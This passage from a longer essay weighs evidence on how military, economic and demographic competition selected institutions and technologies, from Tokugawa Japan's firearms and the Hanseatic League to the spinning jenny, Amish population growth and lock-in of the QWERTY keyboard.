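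However, much of the pressure that Dafoe describes comes from wars that never happen. Rulers reform their armies because they can imagine losing, just as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels to avoid learning from crashes. A historian who reads those rulers' letters may find only admiration for foreign greatness, and Dafoe concedes that this motive is hard to separate from the fear of defeat. This is a serious weakness, because the theory can't be tested against the history of reforms if any reform can be explained as a response to imagined competition.

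One of Dafoe's own examples shows how hard it is to attribute such changes to military competition. Britain long relied on small local electricity systems, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its tradition of local government. Dafoe says that Britain kept them until the Second World War made them too expensive. But in 1926 Parliament had already set up a board to build a national grid, and engineers finished most of it in the 1930s. Military pressure may still have contributed, because the First World War had exposed the weaknesses of the old system. People may also simply have wanted cheaper electricity.

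Military historians should be well placed to settle such questions, but *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (Walton, 2019) argues that they have mostly avoided the debate about determinism and have sometimes slipped into deterministic explanations themselves.

### A simulation of three thousand years of war

Better tests start from something other than the outcome, such as terrain. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, built a computer model to test whether war could explain where large states arose in Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They divided the map into squares about 100 kilometres across. Each square with farming starts as an independent community that can attack its neighbours. Mountains make defence easier. The winner annexes the loser's land and sometimes imposes its own institutions.

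The model covers institutions that help huge numbers of strangers cooperate, such as bureaucracies and shared religions. Communities tend to lose these institutions because they take resources to maintain, but communities with more of them win more wars and are less likely to break up. Whether the institutions spread therefore depends on how intense war is, which depends on military technology. In the model, new military technology appears along the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where people first fought with horses, and spreads outwards from there.

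Turchin and colleagues compared the model's results with historical maps of every state larger than 100,000 square kilometres. The model explained 65% of the variation in where such states appeared. When they removed the spread of military technology from the model, it explained only 16%.

That is impressive for such a simple model, although the researchers already knew the real map when they built it. The large difference between the two versions also shows how much the result depends on the steppe, but being near it might have helped states for other reasons, such as trade. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, later found that both factors in the title statistically predict where large societies arose. But mostly the same team studied mostly the same history, so this is not independent confirmation.

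The model also separates imitation from conquest, which are hard to tell apart in real history. In the model, neighbours copy each other's weapons, while institutions spread by conquest. Turchin and colleagues therefore show that conquest could have spread large states at about the historical pace over three thousand years, but they don't test whether rulers also copied each other's institutions.

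### How slowly groups die out

Conquest works much more slowly when the rivals are small and evenly matched. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated its pace from ethnographers' reports on New Guinea, where small groups had until recently fought each other without a state to stop them. Five reports had enough detail to calculate how often groups disappeared. The rates ranged from about 2% to 31% of groups per 25-year generation.

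A group could disappear without most of its members dying. Typically, its neighbours wore it down over some years and then defeated it badly, and the survivors went to live with friends and relatives elsewhere. Its customs could still die out, because people who move to a new group tend to adopt the majority's customs. Richerson and Boyd argue that this conformity keeps groups different despite migration, and selection between groups depends on those differences.

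Soltis and colleagues concluded that a custom that helps its group would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread from one group to most of its neighbours in this way. The odds equation for a constant advantage gives a similar answer. Suppose that 10% of the groups without the custom die out each generation, that groups with it never do, and that surviving groups split to fill the empty land. The odds in favour of the custom then grow by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation. If one group in ten has the custom at the start, half the groups have it after 21 generations, or about 520 years, and nine in ten have it after 42 generations, or about 1,040 years. Real groups with helpful customs sometimes lose wars too, which would slow the process.

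The counts behind these rates are small, and a much stronger attacker can destroy a state far faster. Spain destroyed the Aztec Empire in about two years. But many modern changes spread quickly among states that all survived. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, other European armies, including France's, copied the Prussian general staff within a few decades. Since extinction can't explain changes like these, they must have spread mostly by imitation, often by governments that feared what would happen if they didn't imitate.

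Milner and Solstad used two hundred years of data in *Technological Change and the International System* to test the idea that governments promote new technology harder when they have more rivals to fear. They measured rivalry by how concentrated power was among states, and found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. Changes in concentration came before changes in the speed of adoption, which helps to rule out the possibility that technology was driving the balance of power, though a third factor could still have caused both. They also found that government policies to promote technology were related to worries about foreign competition, as one would expect if fear was part of the reason.

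### Kings, merchants and city-states

In late medieval Europe, it was far from obvious that sovereign states would win out over leagues of towns and city-states. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of merchant towns around the Baltic and the North Sea, had well over a hundred members at its height and beat the king of Denmark in a war that ended in 1370. The city-states of Venice, Florence and Genoa were richer than many kingdoms.

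Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign states had advantages over these rivals beyond the size of their armies. One was that kings slowly imposed common courts, coins, weights and measures, which made trade cheaper and gave kings more to tax, and the taxes paid for wars. The Hanseatic towns kept their own laws and coins. Their league had no permanent treasury and no reliable way to make a member pay its share, so each town was tempted to let the others bear the costs.

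Sovereign states were also better at keeping promises. A king who signed a treaty could usually make his subjects obey it, but the league's assembly could not make its member towns comply. It was also unclear who the members were. When the English crown asked for a list, the league preferred not to give one, because vagueness let more merchants claim its privileges. Other governments found the league a frustrating partner. Over time, towns left or accepted the authority of a nearby prince, and the league disappeared without being conquered. Its last assembly met in 1669.

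The Italian city-states lasted longer, even though they often governed the towns under them unevenly. Spruyt argues that they survived because they looked sovereign from the outside, with borders and governments that could sign treaties and carry them out. Venice kept its independence until 1797. This comparison supports his theory because size or wealth alone would not predict that Venice would do so much better than the league.

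If states do prefer to deal with other states, sovereign states gain an advantage as they become more common. Each new one makes diplomacy slightly harder for leagues that can't sign a binding treaty. This leaves more room for path dependence than Dafoe's theory does, since leagues might have done much better in a Europe made up mostly of leagues. Spruyt doesn't show that such a Europe was possible, and the economic advantages of shared laws and coinage would have favoured states anyway.

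Outside Europe, states had less time to develop and faced much more pressure from abroad. Spruyt's *War, trade, and state formation* describes how the European model first displaced its rivals within Europe and was then transplanted to the rest of the world. Empires did much of this transplanting and drew borders that independence movements later took over. The worldwide success of the sovereign state is therefore weak evidence that it suited every place where it ended up.

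Even in Europe, competition was slower and less thorough than this story suggests. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), Scott Abramson collected data on every European state from 1100 to 1790. He found that small states thrived long after large territorial states were supposed to have taken over, whereas they should have disappeared during those centuries if gunpowder and larger armies had made them unviable. He used variation in climate to separate the effect of town growth from other influences, and found that small independent states were more likely to form where conditions favoured towns. One plausible reason is that rich towns could pay for walls, soldiers and allies.

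Abramson's data are strong evidence against the claim that war steadily favoured larger states. They are weaker evidence against Spruyt, whose argument is about the form of government. A small principality with clear borders and a ruler who could sign treaties would count as a success for the sovereign state. Abramson's data also stop just before many small German states disappeared. The Holy Roman Empire contained around three hundred territories in 1790. By 1815, after the wars against revolutionary France and Napoleon, only thirty-nine states remained in the new German Confederation.

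Hundreds of small states therefore survived centuries of competition, which then eliminated most of them within a generation. Dafoe's theory can accommodate this, because France had begun to conscript huge armies and being small had become more dangerous. But someone who knew the theory in 1700 could not have used it to predict whether or when small states would disappear.

Competition doesn't always favour the same kind of government. *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* argues that competition tends to produce large, loosely governed empires where states are thinly scattered, and large, centralised states where they are packed together. It also questions the popular idea that war made rulers tax their subjects more heavily. It argues that rulers always have rivals at home, so they try to raise as much revenue as they can whether or not a foreign army is coming.

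### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them, and warlords bought them in large numbers. By 1592, when Japan invaded Korea, its armies were among the best equipped with firearms in the world. The Tokugawa family then won the civil war and ruled as shoguns from 1603. They kept the peace for about two and a half centuries, and from the 1630s they restricted contact with foreigners to a few closely watched ports.

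Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the story that the shoguns then brought gunsmiths under central control and allowed them to fill only approved orders, so production dwindled. In Perrin's account, the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and they went back to the sword. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours a stronger version, in which the government paid gunsmiths not to make guns until Japan had forgotten how to make them.

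Historians of Japan have objected to nearly every part of this. In the 1630s the shogunate set how many gunners each lord had to bring when called to war, which suggests it was not trying to abolish guns. Lords kept guns in their castles, and instructors went on teaching samurai how to shoot. Guns were also common in the countryside. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes how farmers used them to kill or scare off the boar and deer that ate their crops. The shogunate registered and restricted these guns but never got rid of them.

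Japan did give up military competition. The lords no longer fought each other, so they had little reason to pay for better weapons. In 1853, most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, a design that European armies had abandoned around 1700. Hoffman (2015), in *Why did Europe conquer the world?*, explains the difference by comparing war to a tournament. Japan's tournament ended when the Tokugawa won it, while European rulers kept spending heavily on gunpowder weapons to win the next round and learned from each one.

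Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842, alarmed some Japanese officials. By the early 1850s the domain of Saga, which helped to guard Nagasaki, was casting iron cannon using a Dutch manual. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He said he would return for an answer and reportedly told the Japanese that he would bring more ships.

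Fifteen years of upheaval followed. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, tried to resist the foreigners and came under fire from Western warships in 1863 and 1864. Both then bought modern weapons from abroad. In 1866, Chōshū's troops defeated a larger army sent by the shogunate, and two years later an alliance of domains overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. The new Meiji government built factories and an army, abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1877, its conscripts put down the last great samurai rebellion. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

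Japan had thus replaced its military system in about twenty-five years, a small fraction of the time selection by extinction would have taken in New Guinea. Because it copied its rivals before they could conquer it, Japan also kept some control over what it copied, much more than a conquered country would have had. The Meiji reformers adopted foreign rifles and drill but kept the emperor and used him to justify the other changes.

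The shoguns' limits on guns are good evidence for Dafoe's claim that isolation gave Japan a choice and that foreign power later took it away. They are much weaker evidence that a country can renounce a useful weapon. The shoguns had already beaten every enemy within reach, so limiting guns did not give up an advantage over an enemy. They also had selfish reasons to limit guns, since the people most likely to use them against the government were its own lords and peasants. The sea kept most outsiders away, and for two centuries those who could have come had little interest in forcing their way in.

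Japan's restraint with firearms had some value even though it ended. Some eight generations lived without a major war, and their descendants still caught up quickly enough to stay independent. But they could catch up only because Perry came to demand trade rather than to conquer. If he had invaded, Japan would have had to fight with matchlocks and might not have had twenty-five years to catch up.

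## Industry: how factories spread while birth rates fell

Perry's steamships came from an industrial economy less than a century old. Accounts of how industry won by selection often don't distinguish why factories first appeared in Britain from why they then spread to countries that had not invented them. Births could in principle explain the origin of industry while having almost nothing to do with its spread.

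### Did the rich leave more children?

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks births help to explain why industry began in England. He sets out his evidence in *Malthus and Darwin*, a draft chapter of his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*. Before 1800, women had about five children on average, but the population grew so slowly that only about two of the five could have lived to become parents. Families who regularly raised more than two would have made up a growing share of the English population.

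Clark counted the surviving children in 2,731 wills that English men left between 1580 and 1640. The men had 2.79 on average. Those who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two, while those who left £1,000 or more had over four. Poor men might have left out children to whom they had nothing to give, so Clark compared the numbers of sons and daughters. If fathers had omitted children, they would have been much more likely to omit daughters, but the wills name 1.04 sons for every daughter, almost exactly the 1.03 expected if no children were missing. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, likewise found that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest.

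England did not have enough good positions for all these children, so many moved down. Merchants' sons became petty traders, and craftsmen's sons became labourers. Clark argues that they took their parents' thrift, patience and capacity for work with them, through upbringing or perhaps through genes, until these traits were common enough to support an industrial economy. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the British genetically capitalist?* (2007), he claims that selection among English men had rewarded economic success since at least 1250, whereas some other societies rewarded success in violence. Consistent with this claim, about a quarter of English aristocratic men died violently between 1330 and 1479, and the aristocracy was barely replacing itself as late as the seventeenth century.

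The evidence on numbers of children is convincing, but what those children inherited is much less clear. Clark used 72 pairs of wills to show that rich fathers tended to have rich sons. But those sons typically ended up with about half of what their father left, counting their brides' dowries, so money alone might explain why they did well. McCloskey (2008), in *'You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me'*, compares the dispute to a supposed exchange in which Scott Fitzgerald said that the rich are different and Ernest Hemingway replied that they have more money. She puts Clark on Fitzgerald's side and most economic historians on Hemingway's.

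In *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms*, Bowles (2007) doubts that such traits could last long enough in families. Across 859 modern comparisons, the average correlation between a parent's personality and a child's is only 0.13. If fathers pass a trait on by example, the correlation between grandfather and grandson is 0.13 squared, or 0.017. If they pass it on through genes, the correlation between a man and his great-grandfather is still only about 0.03.

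This objection is weaker than it looks, because a population can change even when family resemblance fades quickly. Each person has many ancestors, and the same selection acted on all of them. Suppose that patience has a correlation of 0.2 with wealth, about what Bowles reports for one personality measure and modern earnings, and that people who are one standard deviation richer raise 20% more children. The average parent, counted once for each child, is then 0.04 standard deviations more patient than the average adult. If genes account for 26% of the variation in patience, as Bowles's average correlation would imply, the next generation is about 0.01 standard deviations more patient. Over the twenty generations from 1250 to 1800, this adds up to 0.2 standard deviations, which would make the average person in 1800 about as patient as someone at the 58th percentile in 1250. That is a real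 change, but a small one for explaining an industrial revolution.

Clark has since argued that social status is far more persistent. *The inheritance of social status* (Clark, 2023) traces 422,374 English people born since 1600, and its working-paper version (Clark, 2023) reports that the correlation in status between relatives falls only to 0.8 of its previous value with each generation. The pattern matches a simple genetic model in which people marry others much like themselves. But families also pass on money, schooling and connections, and *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* (2025) argues that Clark's analysis can't separate these from genes. In *Hereditarian Fallacies?*, Clark answers his critics and says he originally claimed that the data were consistent with genetic inheritance. That consistency is weak evidence for genetic inheritance, because social inheritance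 predicts much the same correlations.

Even if Clark is right about inheritance, selection of this kind is a poor explanation of why Britain industrialized first, because it may have affected many other societies too. Bowles lists evidence that the rich also raised more children in Austria, southern Germany, Sweden, France and Tuscany, and among the Kipsigis, a herding people in Kenya. Parents in several of these places passed on wealth at least as reliably as the English did. The timing also counts against Clark, since traits that had been spreading slowly since 1250 should have sped up the economy slowly, but industry took off more than five hundred years later.

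### A growth model with two kinds of parents

A threshold could explain the long delay. In *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, Galor and Moav (2002) modelled parents who differ in how much they care about the "quality" of their children, meaning their health and education, relative to their number. Parents who favour quality spend more time on each child, so their children earn more. While everyone is poor, those extra earnings let the children raise larger families of their own.

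For example, suppose each person must earn 1 unit to survive and each child has one parent, so one child per parent keeps the population steady. A parent who favours quantity could earn 1.25 units by working all the time, so survival takes 80% of their time and leaves 20% for children. If each child takes 20%, the parent raises exactly one. A parent who favours quality spends 22% of their time on each child but could earn 1.375 units because of a better upbringing. Survival then takes only 73% of their time, and the remaining 27% is enough for 1.24 children.

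As quality-minded families become more common, society becomes better educated and invents faster. Faster invention makes education more valuable, so even quantity-minded families educate their children, and growth takes off. But once everyone is well above subsistence, the reproductive advantage shifts to quantity-minded families. If both types spend 30% of their time on children, quantity-minded families have 1.5 children and quality-minded families have 1.36.

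Galor and Moav thus explain both why the takeoff came late and why the selection that caused it ended. *Malthus to Modernity* (Clark and Cummins, 2010) found a similar pattern in England. Rich men had substantially more children than poor men until about 1780, then about the same number until 1890, and fewer after that.

However, the model assumes that children inherit their parents' preference exactly, which makes selection far stronger than Bowles's correlations suggest. Galor and Moav admit that the historical data are too sparse to confirm that such preferences spread. Their evidence is that European universities grew faster than the population, but rulers and churches could have founded universities for many other reasons. The model therefore shows only that selection through births could have led to industry.

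### Why the spinning jenny paid in England

Robert Allen, another economic historian, explains the same events by prices. In Britain labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to replace workers with machines and fuel. Early steam engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, so they were worth running almost nowhere except at coal pits. British engineers could improve these engines because they already had nearby buyers for inefficient ones. By the middle of the nineteenth century, good engines needed only a few pounds of coal for the same work, which made them profitable even where fuel was expensive.

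His most detailed example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one woman spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver from Lancashire, invented it in the 1760s. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 of them. France had only about 900 in 1790, even though the son of a French government inspector had brought one back from Lancashire in 1771 and officials had tried to popularise it.

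Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculates what a spinner would have gained by buying one. The rate of return is the value of r that solves

J = Σ (w·ΔL − m)/(1 + r)^t, summed over t = 1 to 10 years

J is the price of the jenny, w is the daily wage, m is yearly maintenance and ΔL is the number of working days saved each year. Most spinners worked part-time, so Allen assumes they did the equivalent of 100 full days a year on a wheel. If the jenny tripled what they could spin in an hour, they needed only 33 days to make the same amount of yarn, so ΔL was 67 days.

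| | England (pence) | France (sous) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 | 2,800 |
| Spinner's daily wage | 6.25 | 9 |
| Days of wages needed to buy it | 134 | 311 |
| Value of labour saved in a year | 417 | 600 |
| Yearly maintenance | 84 | 280 |
| Net gain in a year | 333 | 320 |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments paid about 15%, so buying a jenny made sense in England but not in France. For India, where wages were lower still, Allen estimates a return of −5.2%, though he had to infer the cost because he had no Indian jenny prices. He concludes that nobody in France or India had reason to pay to develop a machine that wouldn't have been worth using there.

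In *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) noticed the strange assumption in this calculation that Allen's spinner buys an expensive machine and then leaves it idle for most of the year. If she keeps working 100 days and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139% in England and 54% in France, so the jenny should have spread in both countries. Allen points out in his reply, *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), that the return is still much higher in England.

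Gragnolati and colleagues assume that the price of yarn stays the same, which is reasonable for the first few buyers of the jenny but not once thousands of spinners have tripled their output. By their figures, a French spinner who paid herself her old wage would still earn 15% on her jenny if the price of yarn fell by 36%, and an English spinner would earn the same return if it fell by 53%. Allen's wages and prices may explain why English jennies could survive fiercer competition, even if they don't explain why so few French spinners tried one.

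In *Losing the Thread*, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider question the wages themselves. They added more than 1,500 observations to their earlier records and found that English hand spinners earned little even compared with other women. Merchants paid by the pound of yarn, and they found no rise in those rates that would have prompted the invention of the jenny in the 1760s. In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) disputes their reading of the data and thinks they rely too heavily on part-time and low-quality workers. On his original assumptions, the English wage could fall from 6.25 pence to about 3.8 before the return dropped below 15%. His result would therefore hold even if his wage figure were somewhat too high, but the claim that high spinning wages inspired the invention is more doubtful.

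### A culture of improvement

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, gives more weight to ideas. In his 2016 book *A Culture of Growth*, he argues that between about 1500 and 1700 many educated Europeans came to believe that people could use knowledge of nature to improve everyday life. They exchanged letters and books across borders. Europe had many rival rulers, so a thinker persecuted by one could often move to another's territory. In the eighteenth century, manufacturers, mechanics and scientists formed societies and published descriptions of useful techniques, a movement Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment.

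In this account too, a variant spread, but the variant was an attitude that people passed on by persuasion, so it could spread even if the people who held it had no more children than others.

Allen objects that Hargreaves was a poor man who never mixed with scientists, and that his jenny was little more than a row of spindles turned by one wheel. Allen concedes that one exception doesn't refute Mokyr. The steam engine fits Mokyr's account much better, since it relied on the pressure of the atmosphere, which scientists in Italy and Germany had demonstrated in the seventeenth century.

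Mokyr's theory is better at explaining why Europe produced a stream of inventions than why Britain got ahead of France, which also took a full part in the Enlightenment. He and his colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing to Britain's unusually large supply of skilled mechanics. Prices can help explain which machines those mechanics found worth building. Allen's is the easiest of these explanations to test because historians can measure wages and machine prices without knowing which country industrialised first, and his critics have measured them.

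### Cheap cloth, copied mills and force

Once British machines worked well, other people had to respond to them, whatever the reason for their invention. In 1786 a pound of fine cotton yarn sold in Britain for 38 shillings, and by 1807 it sold for less than seven. People who kept spinning by hand could no longer earn what they used to. Weavers prospered for a while on the cheap yarn, until power looms cut their earnings too. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in cotton around 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850.

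Some workers fought the new machines by destroying them. Mobs wrecked Hargreaves's jennies more than once, and he left Lancashire for Nottingham. In 1812, after bands of workers known as Luddites had smashed machines across the Midlands and the north, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of troops. Factories still had to make cheap cloth to win customers, but the state kept their opponents from wrecking the machines, which was the most direct way to stop them.

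The effect on India was larger. Allen estimates that Bengal alone produced about 85 million pounds of cotton yarn and cloth a year in the mid-eighteenth century, when Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton. Indian exports of cotton cloth to Britain fell from about 1.25 million pieces in 1814 to about 306,000 in 1835 and 63,000 in 1844. British exports of cotton cloth to India rose from under 1 million yards in 1814 to more than 51 million in 1835. By the 1880s, imports supplied more than half of the Indian market.

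Force played a part in this from the beginning. Parliament banned most printed cottons from 1721 to 1774 to protect British wool and silk. The East India Company, which gained control of Bengal after 1757, made many weavers sell to it at low prices. In 1813 Britain charged a duty of about 85% on plain Indian calico, while India charged only a few per cent on British cloth. A government in India that answered to Indians could have taxed British cloth and given local mills time to learn, as the United States did.

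But tariffs can't explain the whole collapse. Indian exports kept falling after Britain cut its duty to 10% in the 1820s, and Indian weavers also lost customers in other countries, where British and Indian cloth competed on more equal terms. Machine spinning probably won because it was cheaper, while conquest affected how quickly it won and who owned the mills. Indian handloom weaving still survived on a large scale because weavers bought machine-made yarn. Indian merchants also copied the factory, and the first successful cotton mill in Bombay began production in 1856.

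Japan copied factories, as it copied armies, under some of the same foreign pressure. Treaties with the Western powers kept its tariffs at about 5%, so cheap British yarn poured in. In 1872 the government opened a silk mill at Tomioka with French equipment and a French manager to train Japanese workers. It also sponsored several cotton mills with about 2,000 spindles each, but most of these mills struggled. The Osaka Cotton Spinning Company, a private firm that began production in 1883, did much better with 10,500 spindles and machinery from Lancashire.

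By the 1880s, the machines were much more productive than the jenny. This helped make them profitable in Japan, although wages there were far below British ones and Allen's reasoning might therefore suggest otherwise. The Osaka mill also ran day and night, which spread the cost of each machine over nearly twice as much yarn. Other firms followed. Japan went from fewer than 100,000 cotton spindles in 1887 to nearly a million in 1897, when it exported more cotton yarn than it imported. By the mid-1930s it exported more cotton cloth than Britain.

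Young women from poor villages did much of the work in the mills, and some employers locked them in dormitories so they couldn't leave before their contracts ended. Competition explains why mill owners wanted cheap labour and long hours, but if the law had stopped all of them from locking workers in, they could still have competed.

### Winning while having fewer children

For much of the nineteenth century, some industrial societies out-reproduced non-industrial ones. Death rates fell before birth rates did, and the population of England and Wales rose from about 9 million in 1801 to more than 32 million in 1901. Birth rates later fell too. Galor and Moav report that England went from 153.6 births a year per thousand women aged 15 to 44 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Most rich countries are now below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a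 population steady without immigration.

Industry nevertheless kept gaining share, because it can spread by copying even when factory workers have small families. A mill owner in Osaka with no British ancestors could copy a mill in Lancashire. The number of people living in industrial societies can therefore rise quickly while those already living in them have few children.

The odds equation for a constant advantage can include both effects. Let b be the difference in yearly growth that comes from births and deaths, and let c be the advantage from converting outsiders. If each contact between the two ways of life is equally likely to convert someone, then

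dp/dt = (b + c)·p(1−p)

Suppose industrial societies lose 1% a year relative to the rest of the world through low birth rates but gain 4% through imitation. Their net advantage of 3% a year would take them from 10% of the world to 90% in 146 years. If their birth rates matched everyone else's, this would take 110 years, so having fewer children would delay the spread of industry by 36 years.

"Out-reproduced" therefore makes sense only for factories and habits, not families. Farming spread largely through births, but industrial societies spread their methods mostly to people already alive, which was far quicker than waiting for whole societies to die out.

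Small families can spread by imitation too. Parents may also have fewer children because schooling makes each child more expensive and more productive, and because they no longer need to have five to raise two when most children survive. In Galor and Moav's model, births fall because parents of both types change their behaviour, even though selection by then favours those who want more children.

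But a variant can spread by conversion only while there are people left to convert. Once nearly everyone lives in an industrial society, differences in birth rates between groups within it start to matter more.

### Will the Amish replace everyone else?

Hanson's argument about cultural drift starts with low fertility, which he considers the clearest example of a harmful change that weak selection among cultures fails to correct. In his account, people copy the habits of high-status people, such as long education, late marriage and intensive parenting, and nothing stops these habits from spreading even if they shrink the population. He expects falling population to eventually slow innovation, since there will be fewer inventors and fewer customers for what they invent.

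In that case, groups that have many children and keep them away from mainstream culture would eventually dominate. Hanson compares the Amish and the Haredim to the early Christians, who were a tiny minority in the Roman Empire and later dominated it. The comparison is loose, because the early Christians grew largely by converting adults, while the Amish convert hardly anyone.

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology. According to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, there were about 178,000 of them in 2000 and about 410,000 in 2025, so they double roughly every twenty years. The United States has about 342 million people, 834 times as many. If the Amish kept doubling at that rate, they would reach the present US population after about 9.7 doublings, or 194 years, around 2220.

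That projection depends on how many children stay. Suppose that each Amish couple raises six children to adulthood, that 85% of them remain Amish and that generations are 27 years apart. Two parents are then followed by 5.1 Amish adults, which gives almost exactly the observed doubling time. Changing either number makes a large difference:

| Surviving children per couple | Share who stay | Doubling time | Time to reach 342 million |
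|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 20 years | about 190 years |
| 6 | 50% | 46 years | about 450 years |
| 4 | 85% | 35 years | about 340 years |
| 3 | 85% | 77 years | about 750 years |
| 6 | 33% | no growth | never |

Very high birth rates have fallen quickly in other groups before. Women among the Hutterites, a related religious group living in communal farming colonies, had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century but about half as many by the 1980s. In Catholic Quebec, the birth rate fell from nearly four children per woman in the late 1950s to fewer than one and a half in the mid-1980s. A 1950 projection that assumed Quebec's families would stay large would have been badly wrong within a generation.

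Growth would also put pressure on the Amish way of life. Farmland near their older settlements is expensive, and many Amish men already work in construction, workshops or small businesses. The Amish rely on other people for hospitals, manufactured goods and military defence. A few hundred thousand people can do that easily in a country of 342 million, but 300 million Amish would have to provide most of these things themselves, and might become much more like the people they replaced.

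Hanson has a reasonable answer to part of this. If the children most attracted to the outside world leave, the next generation comes from those more content to stay. Amish retention seems to have risen during the twentieth century, even as televisions, cars and high schools made the alternatives more visible. And if the Amish change, some stricter group might keep growing. His broader prediction, that insular and fertile groups will make up a growing share of the population, is much more likely to be right than any predicted date for an Amish majority.

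His judgement that modern culture is going wrong is harder to accept. A habit that reduces the number of descendants is maladaptive by definition, but people may still have good reasons to choose it. Few people would want to bring back slavery if its abolition turned out to have lowered population growth. Everyone else also has 190 years to respond. Governments could make children much cheaper to raise, or people could start to copy neighbours with larger families, as their ancestors copied neighbours with smaller ones.

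## Keyboards and reactors: how an early lead can decide the winner

Machine spinning beat hand spinning because it was far cheaper, and it would probably have won from almost any starting point. A contest between two new machines for the same job can be much less certain, because whichever gets ahead attracts the money, skills and spare parts that improve it further. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall thought that if several firms all gain from growing, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". But economists had no good way of working out which firm that would be, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

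### Two barriers and a random walk

The economist Brian Arthur dealt with this by treating market growth as a series of chance events. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he imagined two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer, one preferring A and the other B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys once, choosing whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Each sale of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers.

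Suppose that a buyer's preference is worth 2 units and that each adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. For a buyer who prefers B,

value of A − value of B = 0.1 × (adopters of A − adopters of B) − 2

Once either A or B leads by more than 20 adopters, every later buyer chooses the leader, even those who prefer the other.

Between those two points, everyone buys what they like. Each new buyer is equally likely to move A's lead up or down by one, so the lead follows a random walk. Once either technology is 21 ahead, both kinds of buyer choose it and its lead can only grow.

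If buyers keep coming, one technology is certain to capture the market eventually. From anywhere between the barriers, a run of at most 41 buyers of the same kind would carry the lead across one of them. Such a run is extremely unlikely, but its probability isn't zero, so the lead can't stay between the barriers forever. It usually crosses without such a run, and crossing takes 21², or 441, buyers on average.

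Which technology wins is a toss-up at the start. If A leads by k, its chance of winning is (21 + k)/42, so a lead of 10 gives it a 74% chance and a lead of 15 gives it 86%. Even someone who knew everything about the buyers' tastes couldn't name the winner in advance, though they might be sure of it after a few hundred sales. Without increasing returns, the same accidents would hardly matter, and each technology would have very nearly half the market after a million sales. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the first version of the paper, from 1983, Arthur writes that under increasing returns small events "are not always averaged away".

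The worse technology can also win. Suppose the buyers who prefer B now prefer it by 3 units, while those who prefer A still prefer it by 2. If everyone ends up with the same technology, buyers as a whole would be better off with B. A now needs a lead of 31 to win and B still needs only 21, but A wins 21 times out of 52, about 40% of the time.

The technology that would be worth less in the long run can win without any luck. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A starts at a value of 10 units and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. After a hundred buyers, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all bought it instead. No buyer made a mistake, because the first to choose B would have been worse off.

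Arthur found that lock-in can get worse when buyers look ahead. Those who rationally expect others to choose A have a reason to choose it before it has much of a lead.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Nobody in the model owns B and can sell it at a loss to catch up, and the gains from adoption must be large enough to outweigh people's preferences. If popularity could never add more than 1.5 units to a technology's value, it could not overcome a preference worth 2 units, and both technologies would survive. Chance creates the early lead in this model, whereas the starting share decides the winner in the earlier equation with a threshold p\*.

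### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The best-known example is the keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee inventor whose typewriters jammed when a typist struck neighbouring type bars in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the letters. Remington, a gunmaker, began producing his machine in 1873, but only about 5,000 existed by the early 1880s.

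Then typists learned to type without looking at the keys, which made the layout much harder to change. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and students wanted to learn the layout that employers already had. It was also easier to rearrange the keys on a machine than to retrain a person. Between about 1895 and 1905, Remington's main rivals adopted QWERTY too, even on machines with no type bars to jam.

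David thought this had left typists with an inferior keyboard. August Dvorak, a professor of education, and a colleague patented another layout in 1936. US Navy tests in the 1940s reportedly found that typists who retrained on it sped up enough to recover the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

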